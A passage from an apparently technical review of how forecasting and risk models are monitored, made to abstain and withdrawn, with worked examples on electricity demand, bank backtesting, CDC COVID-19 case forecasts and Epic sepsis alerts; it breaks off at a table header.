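With new users, withholding more predictions steadily reduced the error. With later ratings, using the count to decide which predictions to withhold reduced the error at first, then raised it above the level without abstaining. Disagreement between the copies worked much better. A signal based on how recent the user's and the film's last ratings were also helped a little, giving an error of 1.018 with 25% of predictions withheld. Combining this signal with the counts raised the error to as much as 1.043.

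Doku also tried updating the thresholds on recent data, which made the error slightly worse on average. The whole difference came from the first of four periods, when there were no recent data to learn from. In the other three, the errors were almost identical, as one would expect, because moving a threshold doesn't change the order in which a signal ranks predictions.

Another common approach is to train a classifier to recognise cases with exceptionally large errors, which Doku defined as the largest 5% in the training data. The chance that the classifier ranked a large error above an ordinary one fell from 71% in training to 62% on later ratings (guessing would give 50%). Doku calls such labels unreliable for this reason. But withholding 25% of forecasts using a similar score that predicted large errors reduced the error on later ratings from 1.027 to 1.016, a larger reduction than counts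 or recency gave.

The evidence for the two kinds of uncertainty is uneven. Abstention also worked well on three sets of online shopping and advertising data and on 10,000 hospital stays. In the hospital data, a model that assigned patients to types of care was right 35% of the time overall, 64% when it released predictions for only 23% of cases, and 93% when it released them for only 3%. Doku calls the uncertainty there structural mainly because abstention worked so smoothly, which makes the argument circular. The evidence that abstention fails when the context changes comes mainly from the film ratings, as Doku acknowledges, and the differences there are small.

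Even disagreement between models doesn't reveal an error they all share. Five copies of the demand model, all trained before the factories opened, would agree closely and all be 400 MW too low. The company would discover the error only when it compared the forecasts with actual demand.

### Rising error without a failing model

A model's average error can also rise because the weather changed, even if the model is as accurate as before in each kind of weather. Suppose its average error is 200 MW on calm days and 450 MW on stormy ones. Over a 30-day month, its average error is 225 MW if three days are stormy and 300 MW if twelve are.

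Xu measured how much chance contributes to monthly changes in the measured performance of models of early mortgage repayment. A common monthly measure is the AUC, the probability that a loan that was repaid early had a higher score than one that wasn't. Xu kept each month's actual loans and number of early repayments, but drew at random which loans were repaid early, with a fixed relationship between score and repayment. For the model retrained every January, these draws reproduced 78% of the monthly variance in AUC from 2004 to 2015 (95% interval 57–100%) and 70% from 2016 to 2025 (48–100%). These rough estimates suggest that most of the monthly movement in AUC is no reason to withdraw a model.

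Xu therefore monitors the level of repayments separately from the link between scores and repayments. In January 2018 the level monitor raised an alarm for both the retrained and the frozen model, although the test for whether the link had fallen below its limit never did. A lender could respond to a level alarm by adjusting the predicted number of repayments, but would need to review the model itself if the link weakened.

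The electricity company could make the same distinction. Adding 400 MW to each forecast would correct for the factories, but if solar panels change how demand responds to sunshine, the company has to retrain the model. To tell these cases apart, it needs separate records of error and interval coverage for hot, stormy, sunny and other kinds of day.

### Why coverage can't hold under every condition

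Ideally, the company's intervals would contain demand 90% of the time in any weather. Barber and colleagues restate earlier proofs that no useful method can guarantee this without further assumptions. The reason is much like that in Fang's proof about sudden changes, with unseen weather in place of an unseen day. Tomorrow's exact combination of temperature, wind and humidity has almost certainly never occurred before, so the company can't use its records to rule out very different demand in a tiny range of weather around it. To keep the guarantee even in that case, the intervals must allow for any demand, so they have to be infinitely long on average.

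Measuring average errors doesn't avoid the problem either. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility results for the conditional mean and median.

It also helps to assume that demand changes only gradually with temperature, so that days at 31°C are informative about a day at 31.4°C. With enough data, intervals can then come close to the right coverage in each kind of weather, but the company has to trust the assumption.

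Another option is to require 90% coverage only in groups that make up at least 10% of days. A 99% interval achieves this. If such a group had a miss rate above 10%, it would add more than 0.1 × 10% = 1% to the overall miss rate, which is more than a 99% interval allows. But 99% intervals are 57% wider than 90% intervals if errors follow a normal distribution, and the company would need at least 99 calibration errors to calculate one. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do much better without assumptions. The requirement is demanding because it applies to every possible group of that size, even combinations of weather that nobody would think of checking.

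The company can do much better if it lists in advance the conditions it cares about. The simplest method is to calibrate each one separately. With errors from 36 stormy days, the margin for a 90% interval in storms is the 34th smallest of those errors. This works as long as the next storm resembles past ones and the conditions don't overlap.

When they do overlap, as on a stormy public holiday, the company can fit a single formula:

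margin = a + b × (1 if stormy) + c × (1 if a holiday).

It chooses a, b and c to minimise the pinball loss over the calibration errors. At the minimum, about 10% of the errors on stormy days exceed the margin, as do about 10% of those on holidays. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) develops this idea into a method with exact coverage for any finite list of groups, even if they overlap. The exact version includes some randomness, and without it coverage can exceed the target. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the approach to partial membership, so a day could count as half stormy. Its bound on the coverage error shrinks as the number of calibration cases in each group grows, so the bound is loose for rare conditions.

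### One monitor per condition

Intervals calibrated for storms can still go wrong later, so the company also needs to monitor them. It can start a separate gambler for each condition on its list, and each gambler bets only on days when its condition holds. The list might include storms, heatwaves, holidays and very sunny days, or the phases of the epidemic for COVID-19 case forecasts.

As with the ten regional models, the alarm level has to rise with the number of gamblers, here from £20 to £80 for four of them. The table shows roughly how long the storm monitor would take with a limit of 10% misses and the best fixed bet for each true miss rate:

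| True miss rate in storms | Stormy days to reach £20 | Stormy days to reach £80 | Calendar time to reach £80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 5 | 7 | 10 weeks |
| 30% | 20 | 29 | 9 months |
| 20% | 67 | 99 | 2 years 8 months |

Correcting for four monitors adds little delay when the failure is severe. In the example at the start of this section, it adds only two stormy days, whereas a monitor of overall coverage would miss the failure because there is no overall excess of misses. The shortage of storms is a bigger problem, because a miss rate of twice the limit would go undetected for years. The company would have to look for more evidence elsewhere, for example by testing the model on older storms or on storms in neighbouring regions.

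Pooling the gamblers' money can help when the model fails under several conditions at once. If the four share a starting £1 equally, the company can raise an alarm when their total reaches £20. This happens if one gambler multiplies their share by 80, or if two each multiply theirs by 40. The alarm shows that the model is failing under at least one condition, but not which one.

A company with hundreds of conditions or regions might accept a few false alarms as long as most alarms are correct. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025) runs one restarted monitor for each data stream and applies a joint rule to all the monitors' values at each time. The rule controls false discoveries (streams wrongly reported as changed) no matter when the company stops and acts.

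For a model that predicts probabilities, such as a patient's risk of dying, *A grouped calibration test for logistic regression* (2026) combines all the risk groups in one test. The hospital groups patients by predicted risk, using cutoffs fixed in advance, and stores four running totals for each group. In simulations with ten groups, the test detected a model with overconfident predictions 99% of the time after 2,000 patients. The test works only if every group keeps receiving patients, and it isn't designed for unlimited checking. With ten planned checks at the 0.5% level, the false-alarm rate was 3%.

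A single monitor covering all conditions tends to be slow to detect a change that affects only some of them. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) describes a monitor that checks the whole predicted distribution against each outcome. On a standard benchmark, it detected about as many changes as the best alternatives, but it took much longer when the change affected only part of the input range.

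The company's list may also leave out the condition that matters. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) suggests testing for any change in the joint pattern of inputs and performance, which can reveal a problem in one subgroup even when overall performance is stable. Identifying that subgroup is still an open problem. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) tests whether a model performs well enough in every subgroup above a minimum size. This is possible despite the limits on conditional coverage because finding evidence of one failing subgroup is easier than guaranteeing that there are none.

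### The size of misses

Counting misses, as bank regulators do with exceptions, doesn't measure how large they are. The revised Basel standards base capital on expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst 2.5% of days, but a trading desk still loses permission to use its model when it has too many value-at-risk exceptions.

Wang, Wang and Ziegel (2025), in *E-backtesting*, use a bet that pays more for larger losses. Write x for the day's loss, z for the value-at-risk, r for the expected shortfall and p for the confidence level. The payoff on each £1 bet is

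e = (x − z) ÷ [(1 − p)(r − z)] if x is above z, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a bank forecasts a 97.5% value-at-risk of £8 million and an expected shortfall of £10 million. A £1 bet against these forecasts pays nothing unless the loss exceeds £8 million, and then pays the excess in millions divided by 0.025 × 2. A loss of £9 million therefore pays £20, and one of £12 million pays £80. If both forecasts are right, losses exceed £8 million on 2.5% of days, by an average of £2 million, so the average payoff is 0.025 × 2 ÷ (0.025 × 2) = £1, which makes the bet fair. A gambler who bets a share λ of their wealth each day multiplies that wealth by 1 − λ + λe, where e is the day's payoff per £1 bet.

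If losses above £8 million are as frequent as before but average £12 million, the average payoff rises to £2 while the number of exceptions stays the same. Wang and Yu (2026) point out in *E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models* that tail losses can also grow without exceeding the expected shortfall forecast any more often, so counting losses above that forecast can miss the change too.

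The evidence still builds up slowly because losses above £8 million are rare. If every such loss is exactly £12 million, the best fixed λ is about 0.013. Wealth doubles on those days and falls by 1.3% on all the others, so it takes about 470 trading days, or nearly two years, to reach £10. Oestmann and Dickhaus (2026) derive approximate minimum sample sizes in *On E-Backtesting* for cases like this, in which the value-at-risk is right but the expected shortfall is too close to it.

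Wang and colleagues therefore suggest giving early warnings when wealth reaches £2 and £5, before a decisive alarm at £10. The guarantees on false alarms are weak, at 50%, 20% and 10%. In their simulations, false alarms were much rarer. Each of the 1,000 runs had 500 trading days, with losses from a skewed distribution with many extreme values. The table shows how often the test detected four kinds of forecast:

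| Bank's forecast | Reached £2 | Reached £10 | Average days to £10, in runs that reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes a normal distribution | 99.3% | 88.3% | 247 |
| Allows for extremes but not skew | 88.1% | 43.1% | 311 |
| Correct type of distribution | 18.8% | 0.8% | 251 |
| Correct type, expected shortfall reported 10% too low | 47.6% | 6.2% | 264 |

The test is good at detecting a badly wrong model, but it rarely gave a decisive alarm within two years when the bank understated its expected shortfall by 10%. It did give an early warning in nearly half of those runs.

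Wang and colleagues also applied the test to daily losses on the NASDAQ share index from January 2005. The test reached £10 after 713 trading days, late in 2007, for forecasts that assumed a normal distribution. It took 2,889 trading days, more than eleven years, for forecasts that allowed for both extremes and skew. When they raised those latter forecasts by 10%, the test gave no warning up to the end of 2021.

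The test needs a correct value-at-risk as well as the expected shortfall, because if the value-at-risk is wrong, the bet can be favourable even when the expected shortfall is right. When a bank reports only expected shortfall, Wang and Yu start a gambler for each plausible value-at-risk and raise an alarm only when the poorest gambler's wealth reaches the required level. This makes the alarm slower, and for daily losses the method relies on a standard model of how volatility changes over time.

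The electricity company can get faster results by using its 90% intervals. It treats the size of each forecast error as the loss, the 520 MW margin as the value-at-risk, and the average error on days with a miss as the expected shortfall. One day in ten then gives evidence on the size of misses, compared with one in forty for the bank. If the average excess over the margin doubled, wealth could reach £10 in about 110 forecasts instead of 470.

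## Whether the alarm comes in time: COVID-19 case forecasts and hospital sepsis alerts

The detection delays calculated so far end when an alarm goes off. Somebody then has to decide to stop using the model, which can take much longer. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) kept publishing COVID-19 case forecasts for a year after noticing too many misses. The University of Michigan's hospital paused its sepsis alerts within a month of admitting its first COVID-19 patient.

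### A year between the warning and the withdrawal

The case forecasts came from the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected predictions from dozens of teams in universities, companies and government. Each week the Hub combined them into an ensemble by taking the median of the teams' predictions at each quantile. The CDC began posting the ensemble's case forecasts for one to four weeks ahead in August 2020.

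*Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated 9.7 million forecasts from 24 teams up to December 2021. In November 2020, as the winter wave began, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained the reported number of cases less than half the time across states and territories, even one week ahead. Coverage fell below 50% again as the Delta wave grew in 2021 and with Omicron that December.

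The CDC noticed the first failure quickly. Its *COVID-19 Forecasts* (2020), dated 9 December, warned that more cases than expected had fallen outside the forecast intervals for several weeks. It also forecast 1.0 to 2.3 million new cases for the week ending 2 January.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2020 | CDC starts posting case forecasts |
| November 2020 | Coverage falls below 50% |
| 9 December 2020 | CDC warns that the intervals may be too narrow |
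| 6 September 2021 | Hub drops three- and four-week case forecasts from its official ensemble |
| 27 September 2021 | Hub drops two-week case forecasts |
| December 2021 | CDC posts its last case forecasts |

Reich, Tibshirani and colleagues, who included the Hub's leaders, explained the September cuts. They had set no criteria in advance, but after looking at plots of past coverage, they settled on an informal rule. A forecast was reliable enough to publish only if the coverage of its 95% intervals never stayed below 50% for more than three weeks in a row. Over the whole record, coverage was around 90% for case forecasts one week ahead, but below 80% for those three and four weeks ahead. Death forecasts still had 88% coverage four weeks ahead, and the Hub kept them.

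The CDC used its own criteria and could still show longer horizons. In mid-December 2021 it predicted between about 620,000 and 1.3 million new cases by Christmas, according to WHEC's *CDC predicts up to 1.3 million new COVID cases by Christmas*. For the week after that, the COVID-19 Forecast Hub's *2021 12 28 weekly report* gave a range of 1.06 to 2.03 million, more than 50% higher at both ends. Lopez and colleagues found that the last set of forecasts the CDC posted had the worst average score of the whole period. In most locations, reported cases were outside the 95% interval at every horizon.

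The date of the withdrawal is slightly unclear. Lopez and colleagues put it in December 2021, and the CDC's *COVID-19 forecasts* (2021), a file of state and county figures, has the date 20 December. The CDC's *COVID-19 Forecasting and Mathematical Modeling* (2023) says that case forecasts stopped in February 2022. HHS's *COVID-19 Forecasts* (2022), a notice that the CDC's parent department distributed on 26 January, said the CDC would keep collecting case forecasts but would not summarise them until it saw "sustained improvements in performance". The COVID-19 Forecast Hub kept producing ensemble case forecasts until February 2023, but the CDC never resumed publishing them.

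### Coverage by epidemic phase

Lopez and colleagues sorted each state's weeks into four phases using estimates of the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects. An epidemic grows when this number is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1.

| Phase | Definition | Coverage of 95% intervals | Usual mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing | 90% probability that the number is above 1 | Mostly below 95%, and below 50% early in three waves | Forecasts too low |
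| Peak | Between growth and decline | Mostly below 95% | Too low for most teams, too high for several |
| Decreasing | 90% probability that the number is below 1 | Mostly below 95% | Forecasts too high |
| Nadir | Between decline and new growth | Highest for nearly all teams | Forecasts of further decline |

One team's forecasts, LNQ-ens1, had close to 95% coverage in every phase. But the team stopped submitting in June 2021, before the Delta wave, so its record excludes two of the hardest periods.

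These phases can't serve directly as a trigger, because nobody knows for certain at the time which phase an epidemic is in. Sorting weeks by what happened later is also unfair to the forecaster, since even a perfect one will miss more often in weeks that turned out to be surprising. But if growth made up a quarter of all weeks, and a sound model missed 5% of the time overall and only during growth, its miss rate in those weeks would be 5% ÷ 0.25 = 20%, leaving coverage at 80%. Coverage below 50% in several separate waves is much worse.

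### The delay from the forecast horizon

The Hub couldn't score a four-week forecast until four weeks after issuing it, and by then it had issued three more. The table illustrates the delay this would have caused if the Hub had applied its informal rule in autumn 2020. In this example, coverage is below 50% for every forecast issued from Monday 2 November, so each horizon fails the rule when its fourth outcome arrives.

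| Horizon | Fourth outcome arrives | Forecasts issued by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 28 November 2020 | 4 |
| 2 weeks | 5 December 2020 | 5 |
| 3 weeks | 12 December 2020 | 6 |
| 4 weeks | 19 December 2020 | 7 |

The longest horizon adds only three weeks to the delay, but the Hub dropped its three- and four-week forecasts nearly nine months after the dates in the table, and the CDC's last case forecasts came about a year after those dates. The CDC had already published its warning by 9 December, so most of the delay was in deciding to stop the forecasts.

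The illustration makes the rule look better than it should, because Reich and colleagues chose the rule after seeing these failures. They also kept the one-week forecasts, so the coverage of those forecasts had probably not been below 50% for four weeks running, and the first row is hypothetical. Even these dates are too late for the growth in November, but they would have been early enough for January 2021, when the forecasts missed a large fall in cases.

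Sound 95% intervals should miss in two or three of the 50 states each week, while coverage of 50% means 25 misses. Because states' outcomes are highly correlated within a week, as Reich and colleagues point out, one national surprise can cause most of those 25 misses. That is a good reason to count bad weeks instead of bad states, although waiting for more than one bad week delays the alarm.

The Hub could also have used one-week misses as an early warning about the longer horizons. This would have worked in November 2020, when even the one-week intervals failed. It would have worked less well for the national forecasts of January and December 2021, when reported cases were inside the one-week intervals but outside those for longer horizons.

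A trigger could also use evidence that arrives before the outcomes do. In December 2021 the CDC knew from genome sequencing that Omicron was spreading. It had also modelled the variant separately and warned that cases might exceed all earlier peaks, as Nedelman (2021) reported in *Daily Covid-19 case numbers with Omicron 'could exceed previous peaks,' CDC warns*. The CDC could have withheld its ordinary case forecasts on that evidence alone, just as the electricity company could suspend its model on the day it learns about the new factories. Not every new variant causes a wave, so this trigger would sometimes withdraw forecasts that were still good.

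### Poor coverage did not make the baseline better

The Hub also produced a naive baseline, which used the latest week's case count as its median forecast for each of the next four weeks and based the width of its intervals on past changes in the count. If the CDC had handed over to this baseline, its forecasts would probably have been worse. Lopez and colleagues found that the ensemble did as well as or better than the baseline in every state and had a better average score in all four phases.

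The score in question rewards narrow intervals and penalises misses by their size. For one 95% interval, it is

score = width + 40 × (distance by which the outcome falls outside),

and lower is better. The 40 is 2 ÷ 0.05. The weighted interval score combines such scores for several intervals with the error of the median forecast.

Suppose a state had 10,000 cases last week and has 16,000 this week. The following intervals are invented:

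| Forecast | 95% interval | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 10,500–15,000 | Misses by 1,000 | 44,500 |
| Baseline, narrow | 6,000–14,000 | Misses by 2,000 | 88,000 |
| Baseline, wide | 3,000–17,000 | Hit | 14,000 |

The ensemble misses in each comparison, but it is better than the narrow baseline and worse than the wide one, so its coverage alone isn't enough to decide which forecast to use.

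Most individual teams scored worse than the baseline. At state level, only seven models had a better overall score. Lopez and colleagues explain that the baseline's flat forecast was wrong during both growth and decline, and that it beat most teams in those phases only because its intervals were wider. Combining many models protected the ensemble from some of the individual models' overconfidence.

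Reich and colleagues found that the ensemble's advantage over the baseline in forecasting cases shrank at longer horizons, and the baseline was more accurate in several weeks of the Delta wave. A rule that compared the two at each horizon might have switched to the baseline in those weeks. But it would have had the same scoring delay and could easily have switched just as the wave turned.

### Why the CDC had reason to withdraw the forecasts anyway

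The comparison with the baseline matters less if something other than the baseline replaces the forecast. The CDC published no other case forecast, so its fallback was the judgement of officials and the public, who still had current case counts and the forecasts of deaths and hospital admissions. Anyone who had seen last week's count already knew the baseline's median forecast. The ensemble was supposed to add warning of a change, but the January 2022 notice said that people should not rely on it for decisions about the possibility or timing of rapid changes.

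The intervals could also do harm that an average score doesn't reflect. A hospital manager who prepares for the top of a 95% interval expects to run short about one week in forty. If the interval contains fewer than half of the outcomes while cases are rising, and the forecasts are usually too low, the manager will run short much more often, in the weeks when beds and staff are scarcest.

An alternative to withdrawing a forecast was to widen its intervals. Reich and colleagues were starting to test adjustments based on past errors, but they warned that the resulting intervals might be too wide to guide decisions. Better input data had produced mixed results. The Karlen-pypm model, which used data on variants, predicted upswings fairly accurately but then often forecast far too many cases near the peak.

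The case for withdrawal is strong for forecasts three and four weeks ahead, which had poor coverage and lost much of their advantage over the baseline. It is weaker for one-week forecasts, which were reliable for most of the period and might have stayed useful with a clear warning. Lopez and colleagues scored the forecasts, not the decisions based on them, so their results can't show whether officials planned better after the forecasts were withdrawn.

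It was also hard to tell from past accuracy when the forecasts were safe to use. Reich and colleagues noted that longer-range forecasts could look accurate for many months before another sustained failure. If the CDC had withdrawn the case forecasts in December 2020 and restored them after an accurate spring, they would have been in use again when they failed in the Delta wave.

### Sepsis alerts at the University of Michigan

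The Michigan hospital used the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial product that scores each patient's risk of developing sepsis from 0 to 100, and alerted staff when the score reached 6. Staff noticed the problem in April 2020, when nurses reported more alerts than they could handle. The hospital's clinical AI committee paused the alerts between three and four weeks after the first COVID-19 admission.

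Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, checked the nurses' impression against the model's alerts. They calculated the alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's, and aligned the hospitals by the date of their first COVID-19 case. From the third week before that date to the fourth week after it, daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The number of patients fell by 35% over the same period, from 10,159 to 6,634, because hospitals had cancelled planned surgery. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%.

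The rise in alerts has two possible explanations. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) call the alerts spurious in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*. They say COVID-19 changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, so the model misread feverish patients. The other explanation is that the patients were sicker, since people recovering from planned surgery were no longer in hospital and more than a quarter of patients hospitalised in the first wave needed intensive care or died. Karandeep Singh, who chaired the Michigan committee and worked on both papers, gives both explanations in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*.

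By a rough calculation, the cancelled surgery could explain only part of the rise in the share of patients with alerts. Even if none of the patients who disappeared from the wards would have had an alert, the original 953 alerts a day spread over 6,634 patients would give a share of 14%. The actual share was 21%, so about 410 alerts a day must have come from something else. New high-risk patients could account for them, and so could false alerts triggered by COVID-19. Wong and colleagues did not measure the accuracy of the alerts, which would be needed to tell these explanations apart.

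The hospital had reason to pause the alerts in either case. Even accurate alerts are disruptive when nurses have no time to respond. Wong and colleagues add that hospitals had designed their responses for bacterial sepsis, and that these responses may not suit COVID-19. The pause also stopped any correct alerts, and neither paper reports how many cases of sepsis staff recognised late because of it.

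The model had also predicted poorly before the pandemic. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covered 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. According to Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, only 12% of patients with an alert had sepsis during the rest of their stay. A trigger based on accuracy might have withdrawn the model before the pandemic, but these results appeared only in 2021, more than a year after the pause.

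Accuracy also differs between hospitals. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a later study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals from 2020 to mid-2022. Given the study's results, it is risky to judge the model at one hospital by its record at another.

### What a running count of alerts would have shown

A hospital can count alerts every day without waiting to learn who had sepsis, so monitoring alerts avoids the shortage of outcomes that slows other monitors. To illustrate, the table applies a running total to the weekly figures from Wong and colleagues. The total adds up each week's excess over 10% in the share of patients with an alert, never falls below zero, and raises an alarm at 5 percentage points. In the eight weeks before the first COVID-19 case, that share never exceeded 9.6%.

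| Days since first case | Patients | Alerts per day | Share with an alert | Running excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | 9,830 | 921 | 9.4% | 0 |
| 7–13 | 8,593 | 911 | 10.6% | 0.6 |
| 14–20 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15.2% | 5.8 |
| 21–27 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 20.5% | 16.3 |
| 28–34 | 6,475 | 1,478 | 22.8% | 29.2 |

The alarm comes after day 20. Michigan paused its alerts between days 21 and 28, so acting on the count would have stopped them at most a week earlier. If all 24 hospitals had stopped the alerts at day 21 instead of day 28, staff would have received about 9,500 fewer alerts, about 3,100 of them above the usual number. This comparison is approximate because the figures combine all the hospitals, and Michigan's own alerts may have risen earlier or later than the combined total.

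A more sensitive rule could raise an alarm whenever the share was higher than in any of the previous eight weeks, and it would have done so after day 13. But even if nothing had changed, each new week would have a one-in-nine chance of being the highest of nine, so the hospital would have a false alarm about once every nine weeks.

The nurses were therefore nearly as fast as a well-chosen count. Finlayson and colleagues want hospitals to rely on clinicians in this way, by making it easy for them to report a model whose output conflicts with their judgement and by telling them what happened to the report. Complaints work best when a model's failures are easy to see. If the pandemic had made the Epic model miss more cases of sepsis without raising more alerts, the nurses would have had much less to notice.

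Both triggers also require a few weeks of poor predictions before anyone acts. A model such as COMPOSER, which abstains on unfamiliar patients, might have withheld some scores from the first day.

### How agencies check epidemic forecasts now

Forecasters now routinely score epidemic forecasts during the season. Delphi's *Recent scores* (2026), from a forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University, compares current US COVID-19 forecasts with a baseline and an ensemble each week. It also reviews forecasts from eight weeks earlier, whose outcomes are now known, and identifies the states with the largest data revisions. Revisions matter because a forecast that misses the first reported number can still match the corrected one.

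The UK Health Security Agency forecasts hospital admissions in England up to 14 days ahead. Admissions are less affected than case counts by how many people get tested. Kennedy, Ferguson and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England*, scored the forecasts against data finalised 14 days after the forecast period ended, so a full evaluation takes four weeks. But revisions changed the data by an average of only 1.3% for COVID-19 and 4% for influenza, so the agency could get a good provisional score much sooner.

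The 90% intervals had close to 90% coverage over the winter. Coverage for influenza dropped in mid-November, when admissions rose earlier than expected, but was usually above 90% at other times. Withdrawing the influenza forecasts after that drop would probably have been a mistake. These forecasts faced an easier test than the US forecasts did in 2020 and 2021, especially for COVID-19, whose admissions changed slowly that winter.

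Good coverage didn't always mean that the forecasts showed where admissions were heading. The agency also forecast whether admissions would rise by at least 20% over two weeks, fall by at least 20% or stay between the two. Its most likely direction was correct this often:

| Area | Influenza | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| England | 63% | 56% |
| NHS regions | 59% | 33% |
| Local health boards | 51% | 35% |

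Guessing at random would be right 33% of the time, so the regional and local COVID-19 forecasts gave almost no help with direction.

The agency also abstains in a limited way before it issues a forecast. Staff leave a model out of that week's ensemble if its predictions look implausible. Kennedy and colleagues found that these ensembles often did about as well as combinations they tried afterwards, even though the later combinations used corrected data.

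The longest gap in the forecasts was a pause that the agency and its users had agreed in advance to take over Christmas and New Year, when fewer staff were available and data reporting changed. Influenza peaked during the pause, and health managers had to use older forecasts. When Kennedy and colleagues later ran the models for those weeks, the models did poorly, so new forecasts might not have helped much.

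## Setting the thresholds for handover and return

Before its case forecasts failed, the COVID-19 Forecast Hub had no criteria for withdrawing them, and the decision took most of a year. The electricity company can avoid such a delay by choosing three thresholds in advance: the estimated error above which it withholds a single forecast, the evidence that triggers a handover, and the evidence required to return to the model.

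### Release rate, cost or error limit

The company can set the threshold for single forecasts by fixing a release rate, a penalty for abstaining or a limit on selective risk. Franc and colleagues proved that the ideal rule has the same form in all three cases, but the choice among them matters when conditions change.

Suppose the model's average error is 450 MW on hot days and 200 MW on others. A normal summer has 20 hot days in 100, and this summer has 40. The company recalculates its threshold for each summer. If it can release only some of the hot days, it picks them at random.

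| Threshold set by | Withheld, normal summer | Withheld, hot summer | Average released error, normal summer | Average released error, hot summer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release rate of 80% | 20 | 20 | 200 MW | 263 MW |
| Cost equal to a 300 MW error | 20 | 40 | 200 MW | 200 MW |
| Average error of at most 230 MW | 10 | 32 | 228 MW | 229 MW |

A fixed release rate keeps the engineer's workload the same but makes the forecasts worse, while a fixed cost, as in Chow's rule, doubles the workload. An error limit suits a company that has promised its users a certain accuracy, but those users can't know in advance how many forecasts they will get. The company also needs enough past outcomes to rule out luck when it sets the limit.

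### Geifman and El-Yaniv's bound

If the company tries many thresholds on past data and keeps the one that releases the most forecasts within its error limit, it will tend to pick one whose past error rate was low partly by luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give a method that allows for this. It takes a trained model and any confidence score, and returns a threshold that keeps the true error rate within the limit, with a probability the company chooses.

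The method counts each released forecast as right or wrong, so the company must first define a wrong forecast, such as one with an error above 500 MW. Suppose it wants at most 5% of released forecasts to be wrong, with 95% confidence, and has records of 400 days. It ranks the days by estimated variance and tries releasing the half with the lowest variance. If that passes the test below, it tries releasing more, and otherwise fewer, halving the step each time. With 400 days this takes at most nine steps, so each step is allowed a ninth of the 5% chance of failure that 95% confidence permits, or about 0.56%.

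If a threshold releases n of the past forecasts and x of them were wrong, the bound b is the solution of

P(x or fewer wrong in n forecasts, if the true error rate is b) = 0.0056.

A true error rate above b would make such a good record very unlikely. The threshold passes if b is below 5%. With invented counts, the first four steps might be:

| Released | Wrong | Observed error rate | Bound | Next step |
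|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 0.5% | 3.6% | Release more |
| 300 | 4 | 1.3% | 4.1% | Release more |
| 350 | 10 | 2.9% | 6.0% | Release fewer |
| 325 | 6 | 1.8% | 4.7% | Release more |

Releasing 350 forecasts fails even though only 2.9% of them were wrong. The company gives up some usable forecasts to get the guarantee, and it gives up more when the record is short.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. Their network was wrong on about 6.5% of images when it answered every time. They used roughly 5,000 images to set the thresholds and another 5,000 to test them, with only a 0.1% permitted chance of failure for each threshold:

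| Error limit | Release rate in the test | Error rate in the test |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78.6% | 0.9% |
| 2% | 84.7% | 1.5% |
| 3% | 89.7% | 2.6% |
| 5% | 96.0% | 4.9% |

The guarantee holds even if the confidence score is poor, because the bound depends only on counts, but a poor score reduces the number of forecasts the company can release. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, the error at a 60% release rate was 10% when the score was the network's own highest output, and more than 20% when it was the variation between runs with parts of the network switched off.

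The bound assumes that cases are independent and come from a fixed distribution. Daily forecast errors cluster, so 400 days contain less information than 400 independent cases, and the real chance of failure is higher than 5%. After the new factories open, the old record no longer describes the model's errors.

### Newer guarantees

Counting forecasts as right or wrong does not distinguish an error of 510 MW from one of 2,000 MW. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) extends the guarantee to any loss between 0 and 1, such as a capped and rescaled error. For each new forecast, the method uses past cases to calculate a number E such that E × the unknown loss averages at most 1. With a limit of α, the company releases the forecast if E is at least 1/α. Then α × E is at least 1, so the loss of a released forecast is no more than α × E × loss, which averages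 at most α.

This limits the loss per day, with withheld days counting as zero. Bai and Jin also give a version that limits the loss per released forecast. If the company releases 40 forecasts in 100 days with an average loss of 0.30, or 80 with an average of 0.15, the loss per day is 0.12 either way. Bai and Jin recommend the limit per day for someone with a fixed budget for losses, and the limit per released forecast for someone who wants to release only low-risk forecasts. Neither limit includes the fallback's losses, so the company has to calculate the total loss separately. The basic guarantees require exchangeable data, but an extension covers changes in the inputs alone.

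A model can also easily meet a limit on errors by releasing almost no forecasts. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Yu and Liu, 2026) therefore certifies three things together: that selective risk is below its limit, that the release rate is above a minimum, and that the value of the released forecasts minus the penalty for abstaining is above a calculated level. If no threshold passes, the method returns "infeasible", which would be a reason for the electricity company not to deploy the model yet. On one image dataset, the method certified release rates 22 percentage points higher than a simpler bound could, but on another it had no advantage.

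A threshold with a guarantee doesn't necessarily produce fewer errors than an ordinary tuned one. *Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance* (Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova, 2026) compared several rules for checking passport photographs against 14 requirements. When a rule abstained, the person would have to retake the photograph.

| Threshold set by | Decisions withheld | Errors among decisions made | Violations passed as compliant |
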